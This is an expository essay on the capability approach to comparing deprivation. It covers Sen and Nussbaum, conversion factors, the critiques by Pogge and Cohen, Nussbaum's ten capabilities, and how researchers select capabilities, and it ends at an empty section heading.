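# Capability Measures for Comparing Deprivation Across People

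## What functionings and capabilities are

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going and which of two people is worse off. It compares what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, get around, read, and take part in the life of their town. Methods that compare what people own or earn, or how satisfied they are, can rank the same two people in the opposite order.

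The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the concept of capability in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University, and developed it through the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked with him for some of that time and then developed her own version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen wants a general framework, founded on freedom, for assessing the lives people can lead, and he leaves it to the people concerned to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum's version is part of a theory of justice founded on human dignity. She names ten central capabilities and holds that governments owe every person a minimum of each. Her minimum is so demanding that no country yet meets it, though she has suggested that Finland may be close.

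Nussbaum presents her account as a second version of the capability approach, alongside Sen's. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017) disagrees, arguing in *Core Ideas and the Framework* that there is one general approach, on which scholars have built dozens of particular theories about justice, poverty measurement, curriculum design and other subjects. Nussbaum's is one of these theories, though the most influential among philosophers. On this reading, an objection to Nussbaum's ten items is not in itself an objection to comparing people by their capabilities.

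### Resources, utility and functionings

A resource is anything a person can use as a means to something else, such as money, food or a bicycle. Utility is harder to define because economists have used the word for pleasure, the fulfilment of desires and whatever a person would choose. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman without legs owns a bicycle and finds it delightful. She has the resource, and she has utility in the sense of pleasure, but she still has no transport.

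A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as moving around, being well-nourished, reading, voting or caring for a child. Robeyns also counts bad states, such as being ill or depressed, while other writers use the word only for doings and beings that people have reason to value. She grants that the difference matters little in the study of severe poverty, since hardly anyone disputes that hunger and bad housing are bad.

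Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, used the example of two poor people, A and B, to show why functionings differ from resources. A has a higher income than B and buys and eats more food. But A also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished and debilitated than B. Sen thought B plainly had the higher standard of living, because a standard of living is a matter of the life a person leads, and A's larger meals have not given him a better life. Comparing their incomes or how much they eat would rank A higher.

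This case is easy because A and B differ in only one functioning. If A could read and B could not, B's better nourishment would no longer be enough to decide the comparison, and someone would have to judge how much reading counts against food. The example also does not compare their utility, since Sen does not say which of the two is happier. His objection to using utility is separate and concerns people who learn to be content with very little.

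The same split can appear across a whole class of people. Sen points to Britain between 1780 and 1820, when the death rate fell steadily although measures of working-class wealth rose little. From 1820 to 1840, those measures seemed to rise slowly, but the death rate began to rise too.

### Conversion factors

How much nourishment A gets from his dinner depends on his metabolism and his parasites. These are conversion factors, the personal, social or environmental conditions that determine how much functioning a person gets from a given resource. Sen notes that a person needs more food to reach the same level of nourishment if she has a large frame, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has a disease that hinders absorption, lives in a cold climate or does heavy work. She also needs more if she has to use some of her food for guests and festivals.

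Robeyns uses the bicycle example again to show the different kinds of factors that affect what a person can do with a resource. How far a bicycle takes its owner depends on personal factors, such as her physical condition and whether she ever learned to ride. It also depends on social factors, such as whether her society lets women cycle, and environmental ones, such as whether there are decent roads. Many of these conditions can change. Someone who cannot walk will struggle to get around in a place with few wheelchairs, broken roads and buses she cannot board. The same impairment limits her mobility far less in a place where wheelchairs are a right, the roads and buses are accessible and other travellers routinely help. A government that wants to widen what people can do can therefore work on these conditions as well as provide more of the resource.

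Social conversion factors help resolve a long-running dispute about poverty in rich countries. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist, observed that the clothes and shoes a person needs to appear in public without shame vary with local custom. Sen extends the point to entertaining friends and following what other people are talking about, which cost more in a society where most people have televisions and some means of transport. The capability is the same everywhere, but the income it requires rises as the society gets richer. A poverty line in money can therefore rise with national wealth even if the standard behind it does not change. In 1984 Rhodes Boyson, then Britain's social security minister, suggested to Parliament that prosperous people believe in poverty because it pleases them not to be poor. Sen's account explains how people in a rich country can be poor without appealing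 to the motives of the prosperous.

A person with a disability often needs more money to reach the same capabilities as other people and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, also has more trouble earning it.

### Real opportunities

A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if they choose to. Robeyns and Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The capability approach* (revised April 2025), treat a functioning as a capability that someone has realised. Sen shows why the two need separate words with an example of two starving people who are equally undernourished. One is a very poor woman who has no alternative, and the other is a religious man who is fasting. Only the man has the capability to be well-nourished, because he could choose to eat.

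The word "real" excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), an earlier version of the same entry, describes a citizen who has the right to vote and whom nobody will stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no car or other way to get there. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the real freedom. A woman who lives beside the polling station may also lack the real freedom if she risks violence for turning up. Someone who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

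*Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors* (Byskov, Kramm and Östlund, 2024) sets out five conditions for judging whether an opportunity is secure enough to count as a capability. Among other things, a person should not have to compete with others for the opportunity, the circumstances that make it possible should last, and it should not depend on favours. Suppose a disabled woman can go out whenever she likes, provided her friends agree to take her. On what Byskov, Kramm and Östlund call the binary view, she has the capability only if every condition holds, so she does not have it. On the incremental view, she has it to some degree. For measurement, the binary view gives a clear yes or no, but applied strictly it would probably deny most people many capabilities that we ordinarily credit them with, because so much of what anyone can do depends on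 arrangements that might lapse. The incremental view avoids that problem but needs a scale.

A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings they can choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She can take a job with long hours and a commute and earn enough to feed her children, or she can stay at home and give them the care they need. A checklist that assessed each option separately would show both as available and leave out the most important fact about her situation, which is that she cannot have both together.

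A longer list of options is not always a better set. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly improves the set. When a region gets rid of malaria, its residents have no more options than before (they have even lost the "option" of living in a malarial area), but Sen counts this as a gain in capability because the lives open to them are better.

### From resource to functioning

Put in order, the concepts form a chain:

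resource → conversion factors → capability set → choice → functioning

Suppose a woman has a bicycle and the bus fare as resources for getting to work. What she can do with them depends on her health, the state of the roads, the bus service and what her neighbours think of women on bicycles. If all of these are favourable, her capability set includes walking, cycling and taking the bus. If she chooses the bus, riding it to work is her functioning. Any enjoyment she gets from the ride is a further outcome, although the capability approach also treats feeling happy as a functioning.

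Robeyns draws a fuller version of this chain and warns that it is still a simplification. Some constraints act on the capability set directly, without passing through resources. Many gay people are no worse off financially than straight people, but cannot express their sexual orientation in public without risking humiliation, violence or their jobs, and it would be odd to describe this as trouble converting money into something. Following the economist Kaushik Basu, Robeyns adds that an opportunity is real only if it is still available after others have made their choices. In her example, a family can afford higher education for one child, so the youngest has the capability to go only if none of the older ones has already gone. What a person chooses this year also affects her resources and her capability set in the next.

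### Ranking, counting and sizing a loss

Information of this kind has at least three uses. It can rank people by how deprived they are. It can also be used to count the people who are deprived, which requires a cutoff below which a person counts as deprived. Finally, it can measure a loss by comparing one person's situation before and after an event. These tasks are easy to confuse, and they can give quite different answers about the same people.

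Suppose that a town closes a bus route, that the only capability at stake is reaching a clinic, and that anyone who needs more than 60 minutes to get there counts as deprived.

| Resident | Minutes to the clinic before | Minutes after | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user who could never board the bus | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Cleaner | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Shopkeeper | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The wheelchair user ranks as the worst off both before and after the closure, so someone who used the ranking to find out whom the closure had hurt would pick the one resident it did not affect. The number of deprived people rises from one to two because the cleaner becomes deprived. The shopkeeper loses the most minutes but is still the best off of the three. Minutes lost don't fully measure the harm either, since ten minutes that put a clinic out of practical reach may well be a bigger loss than thirty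 that are merely a nuisance.

Sen distinguishes identifying the poor, which he says means looking at minimum living conditions, from the wider exercise of comparing everyone's standard of living. He thought the most basic capabilities, those needed to survive and escape poverty, were more useful for setting a cutoff than for ranking people. Nussbaum's minimum is also better suited to counting the poor, because it identifies who falls short of what justice requires but does not rank those above the line.

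The choice between functionings and capabilities matters most when measuring the size of a loss. Sen imagines a person who chooses one of four ways of life and goes on living that way after the other three become unavailable. Comparing the person's functionings before and after shows no loss, but comparing their capability sets does, because three options have gone. Sen thinks it largely right to concentrate on functionings when judging a standard of living, and claims only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss here. He also suggests describing functionings more finely, so that choosing a way of life over alternatives is a different functioning from living that way with no alternative, just as fasting is different from starving. A comparison of functionings described this way would also show the loss, provided that whoever makes it knows what else the person could have done.

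## Why compare people by capabilities and not by utility or resources

Working out what people could have done is harder than asking how satisfied they are or adding up what they own, so comparing capabilities needs a justification. Sen gave his in 1979, using the case of a man whose disability makes it hard for him to get around. Most people think the man has some claim to help, but Sen examined the leading theories of equality and concluded that none of them could explain why.

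### The disabled man

Utilitarians want to maximize total utility. Extra income usually adds less to a person's utility the more they already have, so a fixed sum produces the most total utility when it is divided so that one more unit of income would add the same amount to everyone's utility. If people were all alike, this rule would give them equal incomes and equal utility. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the equality is an accident of their being alike.

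Suppose that a disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as a second man, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian will move income towards the pleasure-wizard because he gets more utility from it. The disabled man will then have less income as well as getting less utility from each unit of it.

Sen gives no figures, but suppose the two men share 100 units of income. The pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his. At an income of y, one more unit adds about 1/(2√y) to the pleasure-wizard's utility and 1/(4√y) to the disabled man's. These gains are equal when the pleasure-wizard has four times the disabled man's income.

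| Rule for dividing 100 units | Disabled man | Pleasure-wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | 20 | 80 |
| Equalise the two men's utility | 80 | 20 |
| Equalise their utility when the disabled man is cheerful by nature | 50 | 50 |
| Equalise primary goods | 50 | 50 |

Equalising the men's utility reverses the first result, but only because the disabled man is less happy than the other man at the same income. Sen then supposes that the disabled man has a sunny temperament, or expects his reward in the next life, and so is as happy as the other man when their incomes are the same. (In the table, his cheerfulness adds about 3.5 to his utility at any income.) Equalising utility would then give him no extra income, although he can't get about any better than before. The utilitarian has no reason to give him more either, since his cheerfulness doesn't change how much utility he would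 gain from an extra unit of income. A compromise between the two rules would also fail, because it would still use only information about utility.

The philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of "primary social goods" rather than their utilities. These are things that any rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He allowed inequalities in these goods only if they worked to the advantage of the worst off. His approach avoids the problem of expensive tastes. If we equalised utility, someone who needs champagne and caviar to be as content as other people are with a sandwich and a beer would have a claim to a bigger income. Rawls thought people should take responsibility for their own ends, so he would give the champagne drinker nothing extra. But he would also give the disabled man nothing extra,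 because the man already has the same primary goods as everyone else.

Rawls defended setting aside hard cases such as disability because he thought that people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety can distract our moral judgement. He assumed that citizens have physical needs and psychological capacities within the normal range. Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, objects that we need a way to acknowledge an inequality before we can ask whether it is unfair. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that the problem extends far beyond disability because conversion factors differ from person to person. He saw an element of "fetishism" in treating goods themselves as advantage, when advantage is a relationship between goods and the person who has them. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they value income for what it does for people, but they count only people's mental reactions to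 it.

Sen concluded that the disabled man lacks the ability to move about. He called this a basic capability, along with being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in community life. In the example above, suppose that a wheelchair costs 30 units and lets the disabled man get about as well as anyone. If he gets 65 units and the pleasure-wizard gets 35, each has 35 left for everything else, regardless of how cheerful the disabled man is.

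Sen argues from a case and does not claim that disabled people always get less utility from extra income. If a particular disabled man would get more, a utilitarian would give him more, and Sen objects only that nothing guarantees this. The argument also assumes that "utility" describes something real about a person. Otherwise, a utilitarian could reach any verdict by defining utility to already reflect how much each person's claim matters.

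Sen did not claim that utility is irrelevant. He criticised Rawls for treating it as irrelevant, and found it hard to believe that people's interests have nothing directly to do with their happiness. He described capability equality as a partial guide to the part of morality concerned with equality. For example, a woman whose employer pays her less than the men doing the same job has a complaint that doesn't depend on how her life is going overall. He also admitted that combining several capabilities into one index was a serious problem. He kept his criticism separate from his proposal, so someone can agree that utility and primary goods together leave something out and still doubt that capabilities are what is missing.

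### Learning to want little

A person may be cheerful by nature, but in his 1985 lectures Sen was more troubled by contentment that hardship itself produces. He describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied with his lot. It is very hard to believe that this person has a high standard of living just because he feels satisfied.

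Measuring utility by desires doesn't avoid the problem. People whom society has treated badly often stop wanting things they have no hope of getting, partly to spare themselves disappointment. A destitute man who wants only a dry place to sleep, and gets one, may have all his desires fulfilled, while a confident professional with many desires has many unfulfilled ones. If we compared the two by what share of their desires is fulfilled, we would rank the destitute man higher. The economist Lionel Robbins had doubted that anyone could compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen thought that even if someone could, the result would be distorted. An AI system that worked out people's losses from their stated preferences would distort the comparison just as badly.

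Economists also use "utility" to mean whatever people choose, but this is even less useful for comparing people, because each person makes only his own choices. One can ask people whether they would rather be one person or another, but Sen thought the answers were hard to interpret. People also choose some things for the sake of a relative or a football team, and those choices are poor evidence of their own wellbeing.

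Pettit (2001) argues similarly in *Capability and Freedom* that if being free meant only getting what you prefer, a prisoner could free himself by coming to prefer prison. To be free to leave, he has to be able to leave if he wants to, whatever he wants now. A capability, understood this way, doesn't grow when a person lowers his hopes.

The argument about adapted desires is a strong reason not to use satisfaction as the only measure for comparing people. It is weaker as a guide to particular cases, because Sen offers no test for telling a person whom hardship has taught to want little from one who has modest tastes. If someone other than the contented person decides that they are missing something worth having, that judgment risks being condescending. Sen's answer is to look at what people would value on "serious and fearless reflection". He points out that a person can still value something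 after learning to be happy without it. An interviewer could therefore ask people what they value as well as how satisfied they are, and the two answers might differ. Sen also kept a place for the older measures, since happiness is one of the things that make a life go well, and desires are evidence, though biased, of what people value.

### Resources that the public can check

Rawls objected to capabilities on the grounds that a list of them commits the state to a view about which ways of life are worth leading, whereas income and liberties are useful for almost any way of life. Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, defends resources against capabilities but thinks this is a bad argument, because being well-nourished and able to move about are as widely useful as money. He adds that a list of resources can also favor some ways of life, for example by including access to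 Verdi performances. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, uses the issue of neutrality against Rawls, arguing that liberals cannot adequately answer Sen while they hold to the conventional idea of it.

Pogge has better arguments than Rawls. He begins by showing that a careful account of resources can include many of the differences that Sen accused Rawls of ignoring. Someone who sells fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than someone who does the same work in San Diego for $900, because the first has to spend more on heating and warm clothes. A resourcist can subtract those costs, and can also allow for pregnancy, the lasting effects of childhood malnutrition, and injuries from a traffic system that everybody else benefits from. A city whose traffic signals are visible but not audible treats its blind residents worse than others, and it might compensate them with free guide dogs.

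Sen and Pogge mainly disagree about differences between people that society did not cause. Pogge thinks Sen assumes what he needs to prove about these. A man who gets less out of his resources than others can say that this is not his fault and ask for more. The people who would have to give up resources for him can say that their own good constitutions are not their fault either. Pogge argues that whether someone sides with the man or with the others depends on whether they have already decided to compare capabilities or resources.

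Pogge also raises a practical objection. A public standard of justice has to settle how much each person gets and who pays for it. To do this with capabilities, citizens would need to agree on a list, on how to measure each item, on the weights, and on how good each person's natural endowments are overall. Pogge asks whether Stephen Hawking, the physicist who had motor neuron disease, was really worse endowed than the able-bodied clerks whose taxes would pay for his mobility. He also thinks the process would be humiliating, because to make a claim, a person would have to present himself as inferior to most other people all things considered. He imagines officials writing letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored".

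The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a public standard of justice needs an objective measure, and that capability is such a measure. This seems right for many single capabilities. It is at least as easy to check whether a man in a wheelchair can get into the town hall as it is to check his income. Anderson had earlier proposed a narrower standard, under which people are entitled to the capabilities they need to function as equal citizens and to escape oppression. This standard requires checking whether people reach a threshold, not ranking everyone's talents. Pogge objects that a state which gives out wheelchairs for this reason still tells the recipients that they fall short.

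Pogge would rather tell disabled people that society was built to suit others. This message is kinder and often true. But we can know that silent traffic signals disadvantage blind people only if we know what blind people can and cannot do with them. Pogge's account of equal treatment therefore seems to need information about capabilities, even if he would not use that information to define a fair share.

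Pogge's position is most uncomfortable when applied to adults who could not meet their own basic needs in any society, however well designed. He says that others have stringent duties of humanity or solidarity towards them, but denies that justice entitles them to extra resources. In his example, a man in a harsh environment needs 50 percent more food because of his high metabolic rate, and that food takes six more hours of labour to produce. Pogge doesn't think the man can demand, as a matter of justice, that five other people each work an extra hour a day to help him. He concedes that people choosing principles without knowing their own natural endowments, as in Rawls's thought experiment, would probably choose to compensate the badly endowed, but he rejects the thought experiment and keeps his conclusion.

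The man with the high metabolism will still be the hungriest of the six if they all eat equal rations. Whether the others owe him food is a question about justice, separate from how badly off he is or how much a smaller ration would hurt him. Comparing the size of their rations doesn't measure either of those. Pogge accepts something close to this when he gives capabilities an "evidentiary role". He says that if people above the international poverty line are malnourished, the line may be too low. If most of them are women and girls, researchers may have been wrong to assume that households share resources equally.

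### What lies between goods and utility

G. A. Cohen, an egalitarian philosopher like Sen, agreed with him about the disabled man. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen 1989), the man becomes Tiny Tim, who needs an expensive wheelchair but is happy without it. Egalitarians would want to give him one without first asking whether he was happy, and would still want to after learning that he was. Cohen then gave the same man a second misfortune, to show that ability isn't all that matters either. He can move his arms better than most people can, but afterwards he suffers severe pain, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would want him to have the medicine too. We could say that he lacks the capability to move his arms without pain, but Cohen replied that someone who describes the problem this way is really talking about welfare.

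Cohen was also unconvinced that expensive tastes count in favour of primary goods. Rawls had imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If the second is responsible for his tastes, Cohen says, an egalitarian can refuse to pay for them and still compensate people for unhappiness they did nothing to bring about. Some people feel the cold badly and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable in a British winter as their neighbours. They are expensive to satisfy, but they didn't choose to be, and it would be harsh to treat them like the wine drinker.

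Cohen's main objection is that Sen uses "capability" for two different things. Food enables a person to do things, such as work or entertain guests. It also nourishes him, which is something the food does for him rather than something he does with it. Both effects fall between having goods and getting utility from them, a neglected area that Cohen credits Sen with discovering. But Cohen thinks only the ability should be called "capability". A baby whose parents keep it warm and fed is well off in an important way, although it has hardly any power to choose. In later work Cohen complained that Sen's language made wellbeing sound too "athletic", as if a benefit counted only when people achieved it by their own efforts.

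Sen replied that he had never intended this, and Pettit defends him with the example of an unconscious patient. If the doctors avoid a treatment because they know she would have refused it, her preference decides what happens even though she does nothing. People can therefore have a capability because of what others do for them. Begon (2016) offers a different defence, arguing that people can use capabilities to judge whether a distribution is just without claiming that wellbeing consists only of capabilities.

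Pettit's reply works for the patient, who had preferences that her doctors could follow, but it works much less well for the baby, and here Cohen seems to be right. It makes sense to compare two infants by how well-nourished and healthy they are. Sen already calls these things functionings, so he can accept the objection with less change to his view than it might appear. But "capability" is then too narrow a name for everything that a comparison of deprivation has to cover.

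### Do capabilities matter only because they make lives better?

Welfarists argue, against Sen, that a capability is worth having only for the wellbeing it brings, so we should compare people by their wellbeing. No government would spend money to give people the capability to whistle through their fingers, and the natural explanation is that it would do almost nothing for their wellbeing. Welfarists say schools and clinics matter because people who can use them generally lead better lives.

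Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled man, is supposed to be a counterexample to welfarism. Welfarists can answer that disability usually does lower people's welfare and that checking each case would be expensive and intrusive, so the best policy is to provide wheelchairs without asking who is unhappy. Cohen and Sen reject this answer because they think Tim has a claim to help even when we know he is happy. A determined welfarist will deny that he has this claim and spend the money on somebody miserable. Cohen allows that miserable people might sometimes come first, but he insists that Tim's happiness alone doesn't cancel his claim. The example will persuade people who already share this judgement, which is probably most people, but it doesn't prove that the judgement is correct.

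How much a welfarist disagrees with Sen also depends on what the welfarist means by wellbeing. Sen argued against the view that only utilities count. Someone who thinks that hunger, cold or oppression makes a person's life worse, whether or not he minds, has given up welfarism in Sen's sense. That person might describe capabilities as parts of wellbeing and disagree with Sen about very little.

Even a strict welfarist can use capabilities as evidence of welfare. People who cannot reach a clinic or feed themselves properly tend to suffer for it, and a survey can often establish these facts more reliably than it can compare one person's happiness with another's. Pogge can treat the same facts as a sign that resources are badly distributed. But a strict welfarist who became certain that Tiny Tim was happy, and that a wheelchair would make him no happier, would stop regarding his immobility as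 a disadvantage. Pogge would deny that justice entitled him to compensation if he already had a fair share of resources and society had played no part in his disability. For Sen, the inability to move about is a disadvantage in itself, so it would remain one in both cases.

Pogge's objection about weights is the only one that threatens the use of capabilities as evidence of deprivation as well as their use to define it. The objection is weak against findings about a single capability, because a researcher can report that a third of the girls in a district are malnourished without deciding how to weigh nourishment against literacy. But she does have to decide that to say that one of those girls is more deprived overall than a well-fed boy who cannot read.

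## Choosing which capabilities count

The malnourished girl and the well-fed boy who cannot read are hard to rank only because the researcher considers both nourishment and reading. The girl would be worse off on nourishment alone, and the boy would be worse off on reading alone if the girl could read. The choice of capabilities can therefore decide a comparison before the researcher assigns any weights. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, points out that leaving a capability off every list amounts to giving it a weight of zero in all circumstances.

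Choosing which capabilities belong on the list requires value judgments, because facts about human nature don't settle the question. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, recalls Adam Smith's remark that people deprived of education are "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their character. Nobody would say this of a child who never learned to humiliate others, even if the capacity for cruelty is also part of human nature, or of a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. We leave out cruelty because it is bad and upside-down whistling because it hardly matters.

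### Harmful and trivial capabilities

Sen often describes capabilities as freedoms, and development as the expansion of freedom. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, objects that this is too vague, because one person's freedom often limits another's. For example, a company's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Most societies have allowed husbands to have sex with their wives without their consent, and a law against marital rape takes that freedom away. If we counted this as a loss of capability for the men, we would have to weigh it against what the women gain. Nussbaum thinks the men's loss should not count at all.

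Sen answered Nussbaum in a public discussion in 2001. He said that freedom is always good in itself, even though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are unjust by definition. She seems right, since nobody could make good use of the freedom to rape his wife.

Scholars also disagree about whether a harmful ability is a capability. One reason to use the word neutrally, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone studying domestic violence needs to know whether husbands are able to commit it. The economist Sabina Alkire rejects the neutral usage as a reading of Sen. In *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy* (2015), she argues that he could hardly celebrate the expansion of capabilities if that might include the expansion of bad ones. A comparison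 of deprivation should not count a husband as better off because he has the power to hurt his wife, but the researcher still has to know about that power because it affects whether she is safe.

Trivial capabilities are a problem because people can care a great deal about them. Nussbaum notes that motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote and some would want to be paid for voting. Judged by willingness to pay, a helmet law could look like a bigger loss than losing the vote. She thinks justice entitles people to vote but not to ride without a helmet. A trivial capability can also become important. The choice between two brands of washing liquid would matter to a study of health if one of them turned out to make people ill.

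### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum bases her selection on human dignity. She argues that only some living conditions allow people a life worthy of the dignity they have. She asks what such a life requires and arrives at ten central capabilities.

| Capability | What a person is able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well-nourished and adequately housed |
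| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and make choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use an educated mind, and express and worship freely |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without a development blighted by fear |
| Practical reason | Form an idea of a good life and plan her own |
| Affiliation | Live with others and have them treat her as an equal |
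| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, and own property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea and doesn't treat it as a self-evident foundation. She clarifies it by connecting it to other ideas, such as respect and agency. Judging by dignity still leads to different conclusions than judging by satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be content without much schooling, but she thinks that failing to develop the mind of a child with Down syndrome is incompatible with the child's dignity.

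Each of the ten items on Nussbaum's list needs its own defence. Nussbaum would begin her case for play with the many women who do a job all day and then come home to all the housework and care. Their exhaustion cuts them off from friendship, politics and good health. This shows that leisure is useful for other things on the list. But she also holds that play is part of what makes a life worthwhile, and a sceptic could accept the evidence about exhaustion without accepting that claim. She can appeal to dignity when arguing about each item, but this does not prove that there should be exactly ten.

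Martha Nussbaum sets a threshold for each capability, and considers a society that leaves any citizen below one of them not fully just. Her list is abstract, so each nation decides, within limits, where the thresholds lie, mostly through its constitution, courts and legislature. She thinks they should be ambitious but not utopian. For some capabilities, such as voting, the threshold must be equality, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them however many votes they had. Housing need not be equal, since people can have decent homes without having identical ones.

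Nussbaum leaves open whether the thresholds should be the same everywhere. A lower threshold in poor countries seems disrespectful to people who happen to be born there, while a single threshold might override a nation's right to decide for itself. The answer also affects measurement. If one country sets its threshold at six years of schooling and another at ten, a girl with eight years counts as deprived only in the second.

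### Two people below different thresholds

Nussbaum does not allow a large amount of one capability to make up for too little of another. Suppose a researcher scores nourishment and reading from 0 to 100 and sets both thresholds at 60.

| | Nourishment | Reading | Average | Below a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 40 | 90 | 65 | Yes, in nourishment |
| Boy | 90 | 40 | 65 | Yes, in reading |

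If the researcher used the average, she would conclude that neither child was deprived, but under Nussbaum's rule both are. More schooling would raise the girl's average but would not meet her claim to food, just as bigger meals would not meet the boy's claim to an education. Money would help only if it bought food for the girl and an education for the boy.

The rule establishes that both children have a claim, but not which of them is worse off. If the girl's nourishment fell to 20, she would be further below her threshold, and Nussbaum does want governments to move people closer to a threshold even when they cannot get them over it. But Nussbaum gives no rate for trading points of nourishment against points of reading. In 2003 she offered her list partly as a way to compare the quality of people's lives. By 2011 she had decided that her theory of justice should not assess the quality of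 life as a whole, since citizens disagree about what makes a life good. Anyone who uses her ten capabilities to rank people overall has to supply their own method for combining them.

A government that can afford to help only one of two children wrongs the other whichever one it helps. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic, and thinks cost-benefit analysis misses what is special about it, which is that nobody in a just society would have to bear the loss. One option may still be better than the other. Sen takes tragic choices as evidence that some alternatives cannot be ranked, but Nussbaum thinks this is true of only some tragic choices.

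Nussbaum would also ask why anyone has to choose between capabilities. Poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because the family needed their wages to survive. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages. Nussbaum credits the programme with almost eliminating illiteracy there, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. When a government must set priorities, she suggests looking for disadvantages that cause others, which the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call corrosive. Domestic violence, for example, can also damage a woman's health and friendships. A corrosive disadvantage is a good reason to help someone first, but it doesn't show that she is the most deprived person.

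### Sen's case for public reasoning

Sen has often named capabilities that he considers important, but he opposes a complete and permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He compares such a list to a "grand mausoleum".

Different tasks need different lists of capabilities. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Amartya Sen in 1989 to help design the Human Development Index, a rough measure for comparing countries, Sen supported a very short list that they could measure with available statistics. That list would be far too short for a constitution.

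Which capabilities matter also depends on social conditions, which change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary education and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Once the internet had spread, access to it became an important capability for all Indians.

Finally, discussion can reveal capabilities that people had overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had recognised poorly or not at all.

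These are good arguments against a permanent list, but Nussbaum calls hers open-ended and has revised it. She and Sen differ more over what gives a list its authority. Sen thinks a claim about which capabilities matter has to survive open and informed discussion. Nussbaum thinks a claim can be justified long before most people accept it, as the claims of Gandhi and the early feminists were. Even this difference is smaller than it looks, because Sen wouldn't settle a claim by what most people think now. He doesn't think a right is discredited because repressive governments ignore it, and he wants the discussion to include critics from other countries, who may notice local prejudices.

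In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) uses her distinction between the general capability approach and particular capability theories to settle some of the remaining questions. She rejects the demand for one list that serves every purpose, but someone measuring poverty or writing a constitution still has to choose which capabilities to include.

Sen adds that some things matter but don't belong on any list of capabilities. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care. Someone who cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long might therefore give men more medical attention than women with the same illness. Sen thinks this would be unfair because of how the women are treated, rather than how long they are able to live.

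### How researchers select capabilities

Researchers rarely explain their choices. Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, finds that they mostly use one or more of five methods: taking whatever data exist, making assumptions about what people value, adopting a list that already has public support (such as the human rights declarations), asking the people concerned to deliberate, and studying evidence of people's values. Using whatever data exist is fine for some purposes. For example, two economists tested a new poverty index on Brazilian income and education data. Because they were only checking that the index worked, it didn't matter much whether Brazilians would have chosen the same two dimensions, though it would matter in a study of who is poor in Brazil.

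Robeyns (2005), in *Selecting Capabilities for Quality of Life Measurement*, proposes rules for drawing up a list of capabilities rather than a list of her own. Researchers should state and defend their list openly, and explain and justify the method that produced it. They should first list what they would measure if data were no obstacle, then what they can actually measure. The list should include everything important, without items that repeat others. The two stages are especially useful because they let readers distinguish what was left out for lack of data from what the researcher thought unimportant. A researcher could follow all these rules and still produce a bad list, but it would be easier to criticise.

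Asking the people concerned can mean having them comment on a questionnaire that researchers have already drafted. The Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2008) did this when it recruited members of the public for five focus groups to discuss the questions and design of a capability questionnaire.

The Pakistani organisation SUNGI, which Alkire describes, gives villagers a much larger role. Its staff spend six to twelve months in a village, holding meetings and helping to set up committees of men and women, which study the village's problems. The committees then meet for a day or two to choose priorities for a development plan. If the men and women meet separately, each group makes its own choices, and they negotiate any differences. SUNGI began doing this in 1997, after several years of using other participatory methods that it thought did not capture local problems accurately enough.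 By 2006 it had helped villages complete 119 plans.

The process changed who set the priorities, and in particular it gave women choices of their own to bargain with. The number of plans shows that the process is practical, but not how far the villagers' priorities differed from those an outsider would have chosen. The villagers were also deciding what to work on, which is not quite the same as deciding what to measure. SUNGI selected villages partly by whether women could work in the committees, so it was more likely to miss the women whose freedom was most restricted.

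### Who gets to decide?

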